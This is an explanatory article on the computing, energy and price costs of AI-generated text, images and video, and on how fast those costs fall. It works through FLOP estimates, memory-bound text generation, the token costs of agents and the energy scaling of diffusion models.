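# The computing cost of AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and how fast it is falling

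## What is counted: computation, energy, price and doubling time

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. Each request requires a large amount of arithmetic, which occupies specialised chips, uses electricity and costs money. The amounts depend heavily on the kind of output, or *modality*. Generating one picture uses about 60 times as much energy as generating a short text answer, and a video clip of about five seconds uses about 2,000 times as much as the text answer, according to figures compared in *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025).

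Text, images, audio and video are all quickly getting cheaper to generate, but the gap between video and text narrows only if video's cost falls faster. If the cost of the answer and the cost of the clip both halve, the clip still costs 2,000 times as much. Such a *shared improvement* makes more things affordable but leaves the ratio unchanged. Judging whether a saving will narrow the gap therefore requires knowing what the cost consists of.

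### Models, tokens and operations

A *model* is a long list of numbers, called *parameters*, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the user's input. Small models have around a billion parameters, and the largest that outside researchers have run and measured have several hundred billion. In *training*, the developer passes huge quantities of example data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the output is good. *Inference* is the use of the finished model to produce an answer, a picture or a clip. Training a given model is a one-time cost, but each request adds a new cost for inference.

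Before a model processes data, software cuts the data into units called *tokens*. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US congressional commission on China wrote for lawmakers, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may become "un", "believe" and "able". A token can also be a small piece of an image, a sound or a video. Google, for instance, bills audio for one of its models at 25 tokens per second.

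A *forward pass* is one run of data through the whole model. Nearly all of the work in a pass is repeatedly multiplying a number from the data by a parameter and adding the result to a running total. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one *FLOP* (floating-point operation), an arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine performs it. Authors often write the two almost identically, as FLOPs and FLOPS, so readers mix them up. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens them to a stock and a flow: a machine that performs one petaFLOP (a quadrillion operations) per second performs 86,400 petaFLOP in the 86,400 seconds of a day. Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers used for many of the published measurements, has a top speed just under one petaFLOP per second, at 989 trillion FLOP per second in the number format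 that models commonly use.

### How many operations an output takes

A single formula covers all the modalities well enough for comparison:

**computation = forward passes × (2 × parameters × tokens per pass + attention)**

The part in brackets comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), where it served as a quick way to estimate the computation needed to train a text model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses it. The 2 counts the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter takes part in for each token, as *CWM* (2025), the technical report of an open code-writing model, explains. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter and token, because each forward pass is followed by a backward pass to calculate how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice the arithmetic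 of the forward pass.

*Forward passes* is the number of times data must go through the model to complete the output. *Parameters* is the number of parameters used in a pass. Most models use all of them, but a *mixture-of-experts* model uses only a fraction for any one token. *Tokens per pass* is the amount of data, measured in tokens, that the model processes in each pass.

*Attention* is the step in which the model compares each token with others, for example to link a pronoun to its noun or match the left edge of a face to the right. It needs a separate term because the comparisons use no parameters. If the model compares all pairs, attention takes about 4 × width × tokens² FLOP in each of the model's layers, where *width* is the fixed quantity of numbers that represents each token. The computation therefore grows with the square of the number of tokens. Text models compare each token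 only with the ones before it, which halves the figure.

The attention term matters more as the text gets longer. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues implies that the ratio of attention to the parameter term in a text model is tokens ÷ (12 × width). With a width of 4,096, attention adds 2% to the computation for a text of 1,000 tokens. At about 49,000 tokens, it takes as much computation as everything else together.

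*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy use of 46 models on two generations of Nvidia chips. One of them, Qwen 3 32B, has 32 billion parameters and averaged 627 tokens per answer in ordinary conversation. A text model produces one token per pass, and each pass takes about two FLOP per parameter, so an average answer takes 627 × 2 × 32 billion, or about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP, plus a little for attention and for reading the question.

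The modalities differ in every factor of the formula. Text models make hundreds or thousands of passes and add one token in each. Most image and video generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it over repeated passes. They typically make twenty to a hundred passes, but each pass covers the whole picture or clip. A clip can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and at that length the attention term, which grows with the square of the number of tokens, adds substantially to the computation. Parameter counts also differ, often in an unexpected direction. The clip in the opening comparison came from WAN2.1-T2V-1.3B, an open video model with only 1.3 billion parameters. Delavande and colleagues' more detailed, operation-by-operation version of the formula puts that clip at about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. So a model with a twenty-fifth of the parameters of Qwen 3 32B does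 more than 4,000 times the arithmetic for one output.

### From operations to seconds, joules and dollars

FLOP is one of four measures in use, along with chip time, energy and price. People use them interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion.

*Chip time* is how long the output occupies a chip. To get it, one divides the FLOP by the speed at which the chip really runs, which is always below the top speed on its data sheet. The ratio between the two is the *utilisation*. For their video model Delavande and colleagues arrived at a utilisation of 0.456, in line with the 30 to 63% that other researchers report for large models on the H100. Dividing 1.8 × 10¹⁷ by 0.456 × 989 trillion gives about 400 seconds. They measured 410, nearly seven minutes of work for some five seconds of video. (They fitted the 0.456 to their own timings, so the match for one clip is less of a triumph than it looks.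 That a single constant works for clips of very different sizes is better evidence.)

*Energy* is power multiplied by time. A watt is one joule per second, and a watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, so 1 Wh = 3,600 J. An H100 at full load draws about 700 watts, so in 410 seconds it would use about 287,000 joules, or 80 Wh. The measured figure was 79 Wh. The host computer's processor and memory used about 12 Wh more, bringing the clip's total to about 90 Wh.

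An energy figure also depends on which equipment it covers. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates the electricity used by the AI chip, but not by the rest of the server, the network or the cooling. According to an industry survey the paper cites, data centres draw on average 1.56 times the electricity that their computing equipment uses. Applying that ratio raises the figure for the 90 Wh clip to 140 Wh, although the computation is the same.

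*Price* is what the customer pays, and it is the measure least closely related to the amount of computation. On Google Cloud's price list, a million output tokens from Gemini 4 Argon cost $10 until 30 November 2026 and $20 from the next day, because a promotion ended. The model and its FLOP per token stayed the same. Input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens at both prices, although the parameter term of the formula is the same for tokens the model reads and tokens it writes. Part of that difference has a physical cause, because a model can process all the tokens of a question in one pass but needs a separate pass for each token of the answer, and short passes use a chip inefficiently.

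### Why the measures can disagree

These measures don't always rank outputs in the same order. One mixture-of-experts model studied by Chung and colleagues has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, so by the formula it needs about a third less computation per token than Qwen 3 32B. It still consumed more energy per token, because all 235 billion parameters have to stay in memory, which takes more chips.

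A chip draws some power even when it is not calculating, so idle time adds energy without adding FLOP. A job is *compute-bound* if its speed is limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic, and *memory-bound* if it is limited by how fast the chip can fetch parameters and other data from memory. The video model above is compute-bound. Text generation is often memory-bound, but *Quantifying the Energy Consumption and Carbon Emissions of LLM Inference via Simulations* (2025) reports that the usual monitoring tools hide this, because they count a chip as busy even while it is waiting for data. The main remedy is to raise the *batch size*, the number of requests a chip processes together, so that data fetched once from memory can be used for many requests. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. The same model may therefore use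 several times more energy to produce the same answer, with the same FLOP, at a quiet hour than at a busy one.

Chip time is also an unreliable substitute for energy. Researchers who cannot measure a commercial service's energy use directly sometimes estimate it by timing the service's replies and multiplying by the rated power of the chips they suspect it uses. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) tested this method on metered chips and found that the estimates were sometimes far from the measurements, depending on the version of the chip. The method works best for jobs like the video clip, which keep the chip near full power throughout.

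Measured by price, the gap between modalities can shrink or even reverse. eesel AI's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing*, a software vendor's summary of Google's rates, lists a model that produces both text and video at $9 per million text tokens and about 10 cents per second of video. A 500-token answer then costs just under half a cent and a five-second clip costs 50 cents, a ratio of about 110, far below 2,000. At December's rate, 30,000 tokens of text from Gemini 4 Argon cost 60 cents, more than the clip.

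*The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) argues that no single measure of efficiency is enough, and that researchers who report only the most flattering one can mislead readers unintentionally. To explain why a clip takes more resources to generate than a text answer, FLOP is the cleanest measure, because it does not change with the chip, the number of other customers or the price list. However, it is hard to observe from outside, so most published comparisons across modalities use energy instead.

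### Growth rates and doubling times

All these costs are moving, and reports give the speed in one of two forms. Some state a yearly factor ("five times a year"). Others state a *doubling time*, which is how long a quantity that grows by a constant yearly factor takes to double. Converting between them takes one line. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year has grown by *g*ᵀ after *T* years. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

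**T = ln 2 ÷ ln g**

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. Three rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that this research group last updated in November 2026, serve as examples:

| What grows | Yearly factor | Calculation | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading text models | 5 | 0.693 ÷ 1.609 = 0.43 years | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 0.693 ÷ 0.916 = 0.76 years | 9 months |
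| Computing speed that a dollar of AI chips buys | 1.49 | 0.693 ÷ 0.399 = 1.74 years | 1.7 years |

The last row invites two mistakes. Growth of 49% a year sounds like a doubling in a little over two years, but the second year's growth comes on top of the first year's, and after two years the factor is already 1.49², or 2.2. The other mistake is to think that costs fall by 49% a year. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing speed, the chips for a fixed job cost 1 ÷ 1.49 of what they did, or 67%, which is a fall of one third. (The halving time of the cost does equal the doubling time of the speed per dollar, 1.7 years in both cases.)

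The formula also assumes a constant rate of improvement, but real progress is uneven. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. A doubling time of 1.7 years is an average over both periods and doesn't match the rate in either.

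## Text: one token at a time, and why long answers are no longer cheap

A text model builds its answer one token at a time. Each forward pass produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. An average answer from Qwen 3 32B takes 627 passes, and each must finish before the next can begin.

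Each pass takes few FLOP because it handles only one new token, but it uses the hardware inefficiently, and the waste grows as the text gets longer. This waste is easy to miss in short answers but becomes noticeable when models reason at length before answering or agents work through a task in dozens of steps.

### Where the two FLOP per parameter come from

Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers, and the parameters form large tables called matrices. To send a token through a table with N rows and P columns, the chip multiplies each of the token's P numbers by the matching parameter in the first row, adds up the products, and does the same for every other row. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, shows that this takes N × P multiplications and about as many additions. The table has N × P parameters, so the chip does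 about two operations per parameter, which is why the formula has a 2. The count is the same for every token.

A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative versions, called experts, of some of its tables. For each token, a small component called a router selects a few experts, often two, and the others do no arithmetic. The calculation of 2 FLOP per parameter therefore counts only the *active* parameters. Qwen 3 32B, which uses all its parameters, needs 64 billion FLOP per token. Qwen 3 30B A3B has nearly as many parameters, but only 3 billion are active, so it needs about 6 billion.

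### The prompt, the answer and the key-value cache

The model can process the user's question, or *prompt*, in a single pass because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start. Engineers call this step *prefill*.

During attention, each new token needs two lists of numbers from every earlier token: a *key*, used to calculate how relevant the earlier token is, and a *value*, which holds the information to pass on. In text models, later tokens don't affect the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software computes these once and stores them in the *key-value cache*. Without this cache, every pass would process the whole text again. For a 627-token answer, that would mean processing 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 627, or about 197,000, tokens, plus the prompt 627 times.

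The saving in arithmetic costs memory. The size of the cache is

**2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens**

where the 2 stands for key and value, and a *head* is one of several comparisons that attention makes in parallel. *All About Transformer Inference*, a later chapter of the same textbook, works this out for Llama 2 13B, an older open model with 13 billion parameters. It has 40 layers and 40 heads with 128 numbers each, and each number takes two bytes. That comes to about 0.8 megabytes for a single token, which may be no more than a fragment of a word. A conversation of 8,192 tokens fills 6.7 gigabytes, a quarter of the space that the model's own parameters take up. Later models share keys and values between heads. Llama 3 8B, for example, stores them for only 8 heads although it compares with 32, which makes its cache four times smaller.

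### Why one user alone wastes the chip

To produce one token, a chip must fetch all the active parameters from memory, use each of them once, and then fetch them all again for the next token. Fetching and arithmetic can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the pace. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes this for the simplest case, a short text on a single chip, as

**time per pass = the larger of (bytes of parameters ÷ memory speed) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed)**

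When only one person is using the model, fetching the parameters takes far longer than the arithmetic. In another example from the textbook, Llama 2 13B runs on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, which together fetch about 6.6 trillion bytes per second. Fetching the model's 26 gigabytes of parameters takes 4 milliseconds, about 240 times as long as the arithmetic for one token, which takes less than 0.02 milliseconds.

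The remedy is batching. While a parameter is on the chip, the chip can apply it to the next token of a second user's answer, and a third's, at almost no extra cost in time. On this hardware about 240 requests can share a fetch before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In Erdil's model that break-even number is also the best batch size. A smaller batch costs more per token without being any faster, and a larger one makes every user wait longer without being any cheaper. (Real services find the choice less clear-cut. For a model with 30 billion parameters on 16 chips, the textbook calculates 2.5 milliseconds per token with 4 users and 21 milliseconds with 256. Each user waits about eight times as long, and the chips deliver about eight times as many tokens.)

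But requests can share only the parameters. Each conversation has its own key-value cache, and the chip has to fetch that as well, for every token, for the benefit of a single user. For Llama 2 13B with conversations of 8,192 tokens, the theoretical maximum output of the eight chips looks like this:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second | Tokens per second if the cache were a fifth of the size |
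|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 240 |
| 16 | 788 | 2,212 |
| 64 | 923 (exceeds memory) | 3,757 |
| 240 | 964 (exceeds memory) | 4,529 (exceeds memory) |

Batching sixteen times as many requests yields only four times as many tokens and fills the memory. Batching works far better with the smaller cache. Each token therefore takes more hardware time when the text is longer, because there is more cache to fetch and fewer other requests fit in memory to share each read of the parameters. *All About Transformer Inference* concludes that attention during generation is practically always memory-bound, however large the batch. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) confirmed this with measurements inside the chip. In all the models tested, the code that computes attention spent over half its cycles waiting for data, even with large batches.

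Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches. If each token uses 2 of 16 experts, an average expert handles only an eighth of the tokens in the batch, so the batch has to be eight times as large for each fetched parameter to be used on the same number of tokens. This is one reason the energy savings are smaller than the arithmetic savings. By the formula, Qwen 3 30B A3B does about a tenth of the arithmetic of Qwen 3 32B per token, but Chung and colleagues measured 3.56 times less energy.

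### What short and long answers use

Most published energy figures for text come from models running on a nearly idle machine, which the previous calculation shows to be the worst case. Chung and colleagues tried to measure conditions closer to those of a busy commercial service. They ran 46 models on seven tasks. Three were text tasks: ordinary conversation, graduate-level science questions and code completion. The other four were answering questions about images, answering questions about videos, generating images and generating videos. They varied the batch size, the number of chips and other settings, for a total of 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200.

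For text, they waited until the batch was full, then divided energy use by the number of tokens generated. To compare tasks, they used each model's most energy-efficient configuration on the B200. They measured only the AI chips, which account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's energy by the estimates they cite, so their figures are close to a lower bound.

In conversation, with reasoning switched off, the models generated an average of 717 tokens per answer and used 184 joules. On the science questions, with reasoning switched on, they generated 6,988 tokens and used 4,625 joules. That is about ten times as many tokens but 25 times as much energy, so each token must also have taken more energy.

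Qwen 3 32B can work in both modes, which makes it possible to see why. All these figures come from a single B200:

| | Conversation | Science questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch that fits | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token at batch size 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per token at the largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J |

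The answer with reasoning uses 23 times as much energy, which is the product of three factors in the table. It has 11 times as many tokens. Each token takes 1.5 times as much energy at the same batch size, because there is a longer cache to fetch. The longer caches also fill the memory, so the batch has to shrink from 512 to 128, which multiplies the energy by another 1.4.

Generating the answer took 4 × 10¹³ FLOP and 95 joules, or about 420 billion FLOP per joule. The figure for the five-second video clip from the opening comparison was about 630 billion, on the older H100. So text does less arithmetic per joule than video, even in a full batch on a newer chip.

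In some cases, only a lack of memory prevents the three- to fivefold saving that larger batches can bring. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, fits on one H100 but leaves room for a batch of only 64. Adding a second H100 raises the maximum batch to 2,048 and cuts the energy at the best setting by 68%, even with both chips running.

The factor of 25 reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as the use of reasoning. Chung and colleagues compared easy chat with hard science questions, and a hard question takes a longer answer in either mode. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B the same two sets of mathematics problems with and without reasoning, on a server with two Nvidia Blackwell chips. Reasoning increased the number of tokens by 75% on the harder set and 21% on the easier one, and energy rose by the same proportions. Without reasoning,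 the model still wrote about 6,000 tokens per hard problem, presumably because it put its working into the answer instead.

Energy per token in that experiment hardly changed with length, unlike in the Qwen 3 32B figures, because Luo and colleagues ran one problem at a time. With a batch of one, fetching the parameters far outweighs everything else, so a longer cache makes little difference, and the batch cannot get any smaller. Each token took 29.8 joules for the whole server, 32 times the 0.92 joules it took when the same server handled a stream of 16 chat requests per second.

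Commercial services run larger models than Qwen 3 32B, and a full account of their energy use includes the rest of the data centre. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2026), in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimate a median of 0.31 Wh (about 1,100 joules) per query for large models in efficient, busy deployments, in line with the 0.24 Wh that Google gives for a typical prompt. They estimate that long reasoning and agentic queries use more than ten times as much, and attribute this to the same two causes, more tokens and smaller batches.

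### Agents: reading the same text a hundred times

An *agent* is a model run in a loop by software that gives it a task and a set of tools, such as a file viewer or a command line. The model writes an instruction, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on all the text so far. A programming task may take dozens or hundreds of these runs.

The text grows with each call, and every call starts by taking in all of it. If each of *n* calls adds *c* tokens, the total number of tokens the model takes in is

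**c × (1 + 2 + … + n) = c × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2**

If each of 100 calls adds 2,000 tokens, the text ends up 200,000 tokens long, but the model's input across all the calls totals 10.1 million tokens. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples that input.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, counted the tokens for eight leading models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Each model attempted each problem four times. On average the agents used 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a reasoning problem answered in one go. Nearly all the difference came from input. (Bai and colleagues call the growth in input tokens exponential. With steps of similar size it is quadratic, which is bad enough.)

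Much of this token use did not improve the results. Of the four attempts at a problem, the one that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many, but accuracy levelled off at moderate token use. In the attempts that used the most tokens, the agents kept opening and editing the same files. The models' own forecasts of how many tokens a task would take correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use and were consistently too low. Adding more agents doesn't save energy either. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared set-ups of increasing complexity on 15 combinations of software task and hardware. The set-up without any agent used the least energy in 11 of them, and the multi-agent set-up in none, although the multi-agent set-up gave the best results at finding security flaws.

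Luo and colleagues measured the energy use of a whole server while an agent worked through 50 programming problems of the same kind. An average task used 2,989 kilojoules, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours. That equals about 35 minutes at the server's average power of 1,406 watts, or about 51,000 output tokens at the measured 58.4 joules per token. While the agent's tools ran, the AI chips were nearly idle but still drew about 150 watts, and the ordinary processors stayed busy.

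Those 58.4 joules per token are 63 times what the server needed for its stream of chat requests. Most of the gap comes from running one request at a time, which accounts for a factor of 32, as the mathematics problems showed. Growing context and waiting for tools account for the remaining factor of 2. A commercial service would batch many agents together. At the rate for chat, the same 51,000 tokens would take 13 Wh instead of 830, but agents' long caches keep a real service well above that. A personal device has no other users' requests to batch. *AgentStop* (2026), which proposes ending runs early when they are likely to fail, cites tests in which a small model used about 0.1% of an iPhone 14 Pro's battery for every 100 tokens it wrote. At that rate, writing 51,000 tokens would drain half the battery, not counting the energy used to process the input.

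### Estimates for commercial agents

No provider has published metered energy for an agent session, so outsiders estimate it from logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, records the exact number of tokens in each call, and users can multiply these by an estimated energy per token. Couch (2026) did this in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, scaling up from published figures for a median chat query. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather followed with *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026) in The Climate Brink, using eight weeks of his own logs, in which 1,138 typed prompts set off more than 14,000 model calls. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, used two estimators to analyse 42 sessions from ten weeks of one engineer's work.

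| Logs | Tokens | Estimated energy | Energy per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, median session | 592,000 | 41 Wh | 69 Wh |
| Hausfather, eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, output-based estimator | 0.99 billion | 10 kWh | 10 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, estimator that includes the cache | 0.99 billion | 248 kWh | 250 Wh |

Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, 15 times as much as Couch's, mostly because it processed about ten million tokens, 17 times as many. Their estimates of energy per token are close, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hausfather used Couch's figures for one of three methods.

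The main dispute is over how much energy it takes to reuse text the model has already processed. Providers keep the key-value cache between calls, so the model doesn't have to recompute the agent's earlier text in full. In both large sets of logs, about 95% of all tokens were reused this way, as *cache reads*, and only 0.4% were the model's output. Hausfather assumed that a cache read takes 10% of the energy of a new input token, because Anthropic charges 10% of the price. Varying that energy share from 1% to 25%, and using the different methods, gives an eight-week total of 70 to 330 kWh.

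Vartziotis and colleagues modelled the physics instead. A cached token skips the arithmetic of the first reading, but the chip still has to fetch its keys and values for every new token the model writes. In their model, these fetches make up about 90% of the energy. Leaving out the cached tokens lowers the total from 248 to 37 kWh, and treating them all as new text raises it to 456 kWh. The lower estimator in the table, a widely used tool called EcoLogits, has no term for the length of the text, so its estimate is almost certainly too low for agents. The higher estimator was calibrated on requests of 500 tokens in and 500 out, but the texts in these sessions were over a hundred times as long. Its creators place their result at or towards the high end of the plausible range. A true value of several tens of watt-hours per million tokens would fit all of this, but only a provider's own meter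 readings could confirm it.

One practical result that depends less on the exact figure is that the text the agent carried along grew more than fivefold over a session and consisted mostly of leftovers from earlier tasks. If the engineer had opened a new session for every task, the higher estimate would have fallen by at most about 60%, since an agent without its history would have to look some things up again.

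### What the companies say

Companies that sell agents to consumers have begun to complain about the cost. Elon Musk said in November 2026 that the cost of running Grok Bot, a personal assistant from SpaceX, was "unsustainably high relative to revenue" (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). The service had 800,000 paying weekly users by then (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters that Dots, OpenAI's always-on assistants, were "on the compute heavy side".

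Neither of them gave a figure, and Musk was also explaining why users were hitting their limits sooner. Part of the expense comes from giving each Dot its own cloud computer rather than from generating text. The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. OpenAI offers Dots to individuals only with a $100-a-month subscription, and it has started sending some of the Dots' tasks to Terra, a smaller model than the one that originally handled them all. Among customers, Apple and Goldman Sachs have moved to cap what some employees may spend on AI, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Dots are coming up against the price of privacy*.

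Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, told Nolan that Terra does better than the larger model in some areas at "a tenth of the price". Text prices have been falling in general, but a tenfold saving per token does not make up for an agent that uses a thousand times as many tokens as a chat. A short text answer takes little energy, but a finished agent task can take more than a video clip. The agent sessions above used between 41 and 830 Wh, compared with about 90 Wh for the five-second clip.

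## Images and audio: many passes over a compressed version

A text model sends each token of its answer through its parameters once. A typical image generator sends every token of the picture through its parameters dozens of times, and a single pass over the picture can take more arithmetic than a whole text answer. Sound generators use either design, but they need far less arithmetic than image generators, mainly because sound compresses into very few tokens.

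### How a diffusion model makes a picture

First, a *text encoder*, usually a language model, turns the prompt into lists of numbers that the rest of the system can use. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system whose encoder is Qwen3-VL, a model for understanding both text and pictures. The encoder runs once per picture.

The image generator works on a compressed version of the picture, called the *latent*, rather than on pixels. The latent is made by an *autoencoder*, a separate model that learns to shrink pictures and restore them. *Generative Models* (2026) reports that in the first version of Stable Diffusion, an early open image model, the latent has one-eighth the height and width of the picture and four numbers at each position. A picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers, three colour values for each pixel. Its latent has 65,536, which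 is 48 times fewer.

A diffusion model learns to recover such latents from noise. Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Audio 3*, describe a version of the method that recent image models also use. During training, software mixes each latent with random noise in varying proportions:

**noisy latent = (1 − t) × latent + t × noise**

The latent is clean when *t* is 0 and pure noise when *t* is 1. The model receives the noisy latent, the value of *t* and the prompt, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the clean latent. To make a new picture, software starts from pure noise, runs the model, and subtracts a small part of the predicted difference. It repeats this *denoising step* on each slightly cleaner result until *t* reaches 0.

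The model needs more than one step because its prediction is imperfect. Countless pictures could have produced the same noisy image, and the model's best guess is something like their average, which lacks fine detail. Each small step toward that guess leaves fewer possible pictures, so the next guess is sharper. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) gives the usual number of passes as tens to hundreds per image.

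Many models also use *classifier-free guidance* to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. In every step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and software exaggerates the difference between them:

**guided prediction = without prompt + scale × (with prompt − without prompt)**

Guidance takes two passes per step. Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* that it multiplied the energy for a large picture by 1.95 in one model and 2.01 in another. Some newer models avoid the second pass, including FLUX.2 dev, a 32-billion-parameter model that Black Forest Labs (2025) released for anyone to download. Its model card, *FLUX.2 dev*, lists "guidance distillation", meaning that the developers trained the model to produce the guided prediction directly.

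Finally, the second half of the autoencoder, the *decoder*, turns the clean latent into pixels. Like the text encoder, it runs once. Iyengar and colleagues calculated that denoising accounts for over 90% of the FLOP even with only ten steps, so an estimate can leave out everything else.

### The arithmetic for one picture

Qwen-Image, Alibaba's 20-billion-parameter open model, released in 2025, is a good worked example because enough of its design is public. Its latent is one-eighth as high and wide as the picture, and the model treats each 2 × 2 block of positions as one token. A 1024 × 1024 picture therefore has 64 × 64, or 4,096, tokens. The model has 60 layers and a width of 3,072.

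Qwen-Image has one set of weights for text tokens and another for image tokens. By the formula that Iyengar and colleagues use, an image token passes through only about 6.8 billion of the model's 20 billion parameters. The sample code that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, publishes with the model uses 50 steps with guidance switched on, which makes 100 passes.

| Part of the calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|
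| Parameter term for one pass: 2 × 6.8 billion × 4,096 | 5.6 × 10¹³ |
| Attention for one pass: 4 × 3,072 × 4,096² × 60 layers | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| One pass | 6.8 × 10¹³ |
| One picture: 100 passes | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ |

(Iyengar and colleagues count half as much attention, as for a text model, and so arrive at 6.2 × 10¹³ per pass. An image model compares all pairs of tokens, so the full amount seems right here.)

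An average answer from Qwen 3 32B took 4 × 10¹³ FLOP. A single pass over the picture takes 1.7 times as much computation as that answer, and the whole picture takes 170 times as much. An H100 would need about 15 seconds to generate the picture at the utilisation Delavande and colleagues found for their video model.

The computation needed rises steeply with the size of the picture. A 2048 × 2048 image has four times as many tokens, so the parameter term grows by a factor of 4 and the attention term by a factor of 16. In total, each pass takes 6.2 times as much computation.

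Stronger compression has the opposite effect. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives the number of tokens as height × width ÷ f², where *f* is the factor by which the autoencoder shrinks each side. The usual value is 8, and the new autoencoders raise it to 16 or 32. Qwen-Image already gets the effect of 16 by grouping its tokens in blocks, so only 32 would reduce its token count. That would leave 1,024 tokens and cut the computation per pass by a factor of 4.6. To preserve detail, each position in the latent has to hold more numbers, but this adds almost no arithmetic because the generator converts every token to the same width. Most of the saving in this example comes from the parameter term. Attention, whose quadratic growth is the report's justification for stronger compression, makes up only 18% of the total.

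A smaller parameter count doesn't always mean less arithmetic. Qwen-Image-2.1, which Alibaba released in September 2026, has only 7 billion parameters in the part that generates the picture, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*. But its 32 layers are "single-stream", meaning text and image tokens share one set of weights, so each image token passes through nearly all 7 billion parameters. That is about as many as an image token passes through in the older 20-billion-parameter model. The new design clearly saves memory, which matters to people with a single graphics card at home. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reports that the model makes a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer card from 2020.

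### Does energy follow the arithmetic?

FLOP should be a better guide to energy for images than for text, because in each pass the chip applies every parameter it fetches to 4,096 tokens of the same picture. A text model would need to serve thousands of users at once to use each fetched parameter as many times.

Iyengar and colleagues tested this on four open models. Stable Diffusion 2, the oldest and smallest, has 865 million parameters and an older design built mostly on convolutions, which combine neighbouring points of the picture. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Flux.1 dev and Qwen-Image have 8, 12 and 20 billion parameters and use attention throughout. The researchers varied the number of steps from 10 to 50, the picture size from 256 × 256 to 1024 × 1024, the precision of the numbers (16 or 32 bits), guidance, and the number of prompts, which gave 240 possible combinations per model and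 chip. They could run complete sets only on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, and took smaller samples on two workstation cards. Each chip made one picture at a time, and the researchers subtracted the power it draws when idle.

They then fitted a formula in which energy is proportional to FLOP raised to a power α, with correction factors for precision, chip and picture size. An α of 1 would mean that energy rises in direct proportion to the amount of arithmetic. For the three larger models on the A100, α was between 0.969 and 0.992. R², which is 1 when the formula explains all the variation, was at least 0.99.

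That result is impressive, but easier to achieve than it sounds, because most of the variation within one model comes from repeating the same work. Fifty steps take five times as much work as ten, and a hundred prompts take four times as much as 25, so energy and FLOP are almost certain to rise together.

Energy use is harder to predict for models the formula wasn't fitted to. When Iyengar and colleagues fitted it to two of the large models and used it on the third, the predictions were close, except for small pictures from Qwen-Image, which used more energy than predicted. By the calculation above, a 1024 × 1024 picture takes 19 times as much arithmetic as a 256 × 256 one, but with guidance and 50 steps it used only 7.4 times the energy. The researchers suspect that fetching data from memory accounts for a larger share of the energy in the small picture, which has just 256 tokens. Between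 Stable Diffusion 2 and the newer designs, the formula still ranked the configurations almost correctly (with correlations above 0.9), but the predicted amounts were less accurate. The formula also needs a correction when used for another chip, because chips differ in the energy they use for the same arithmetic. One of the workstation cards used 36 to 57% more than the A100.

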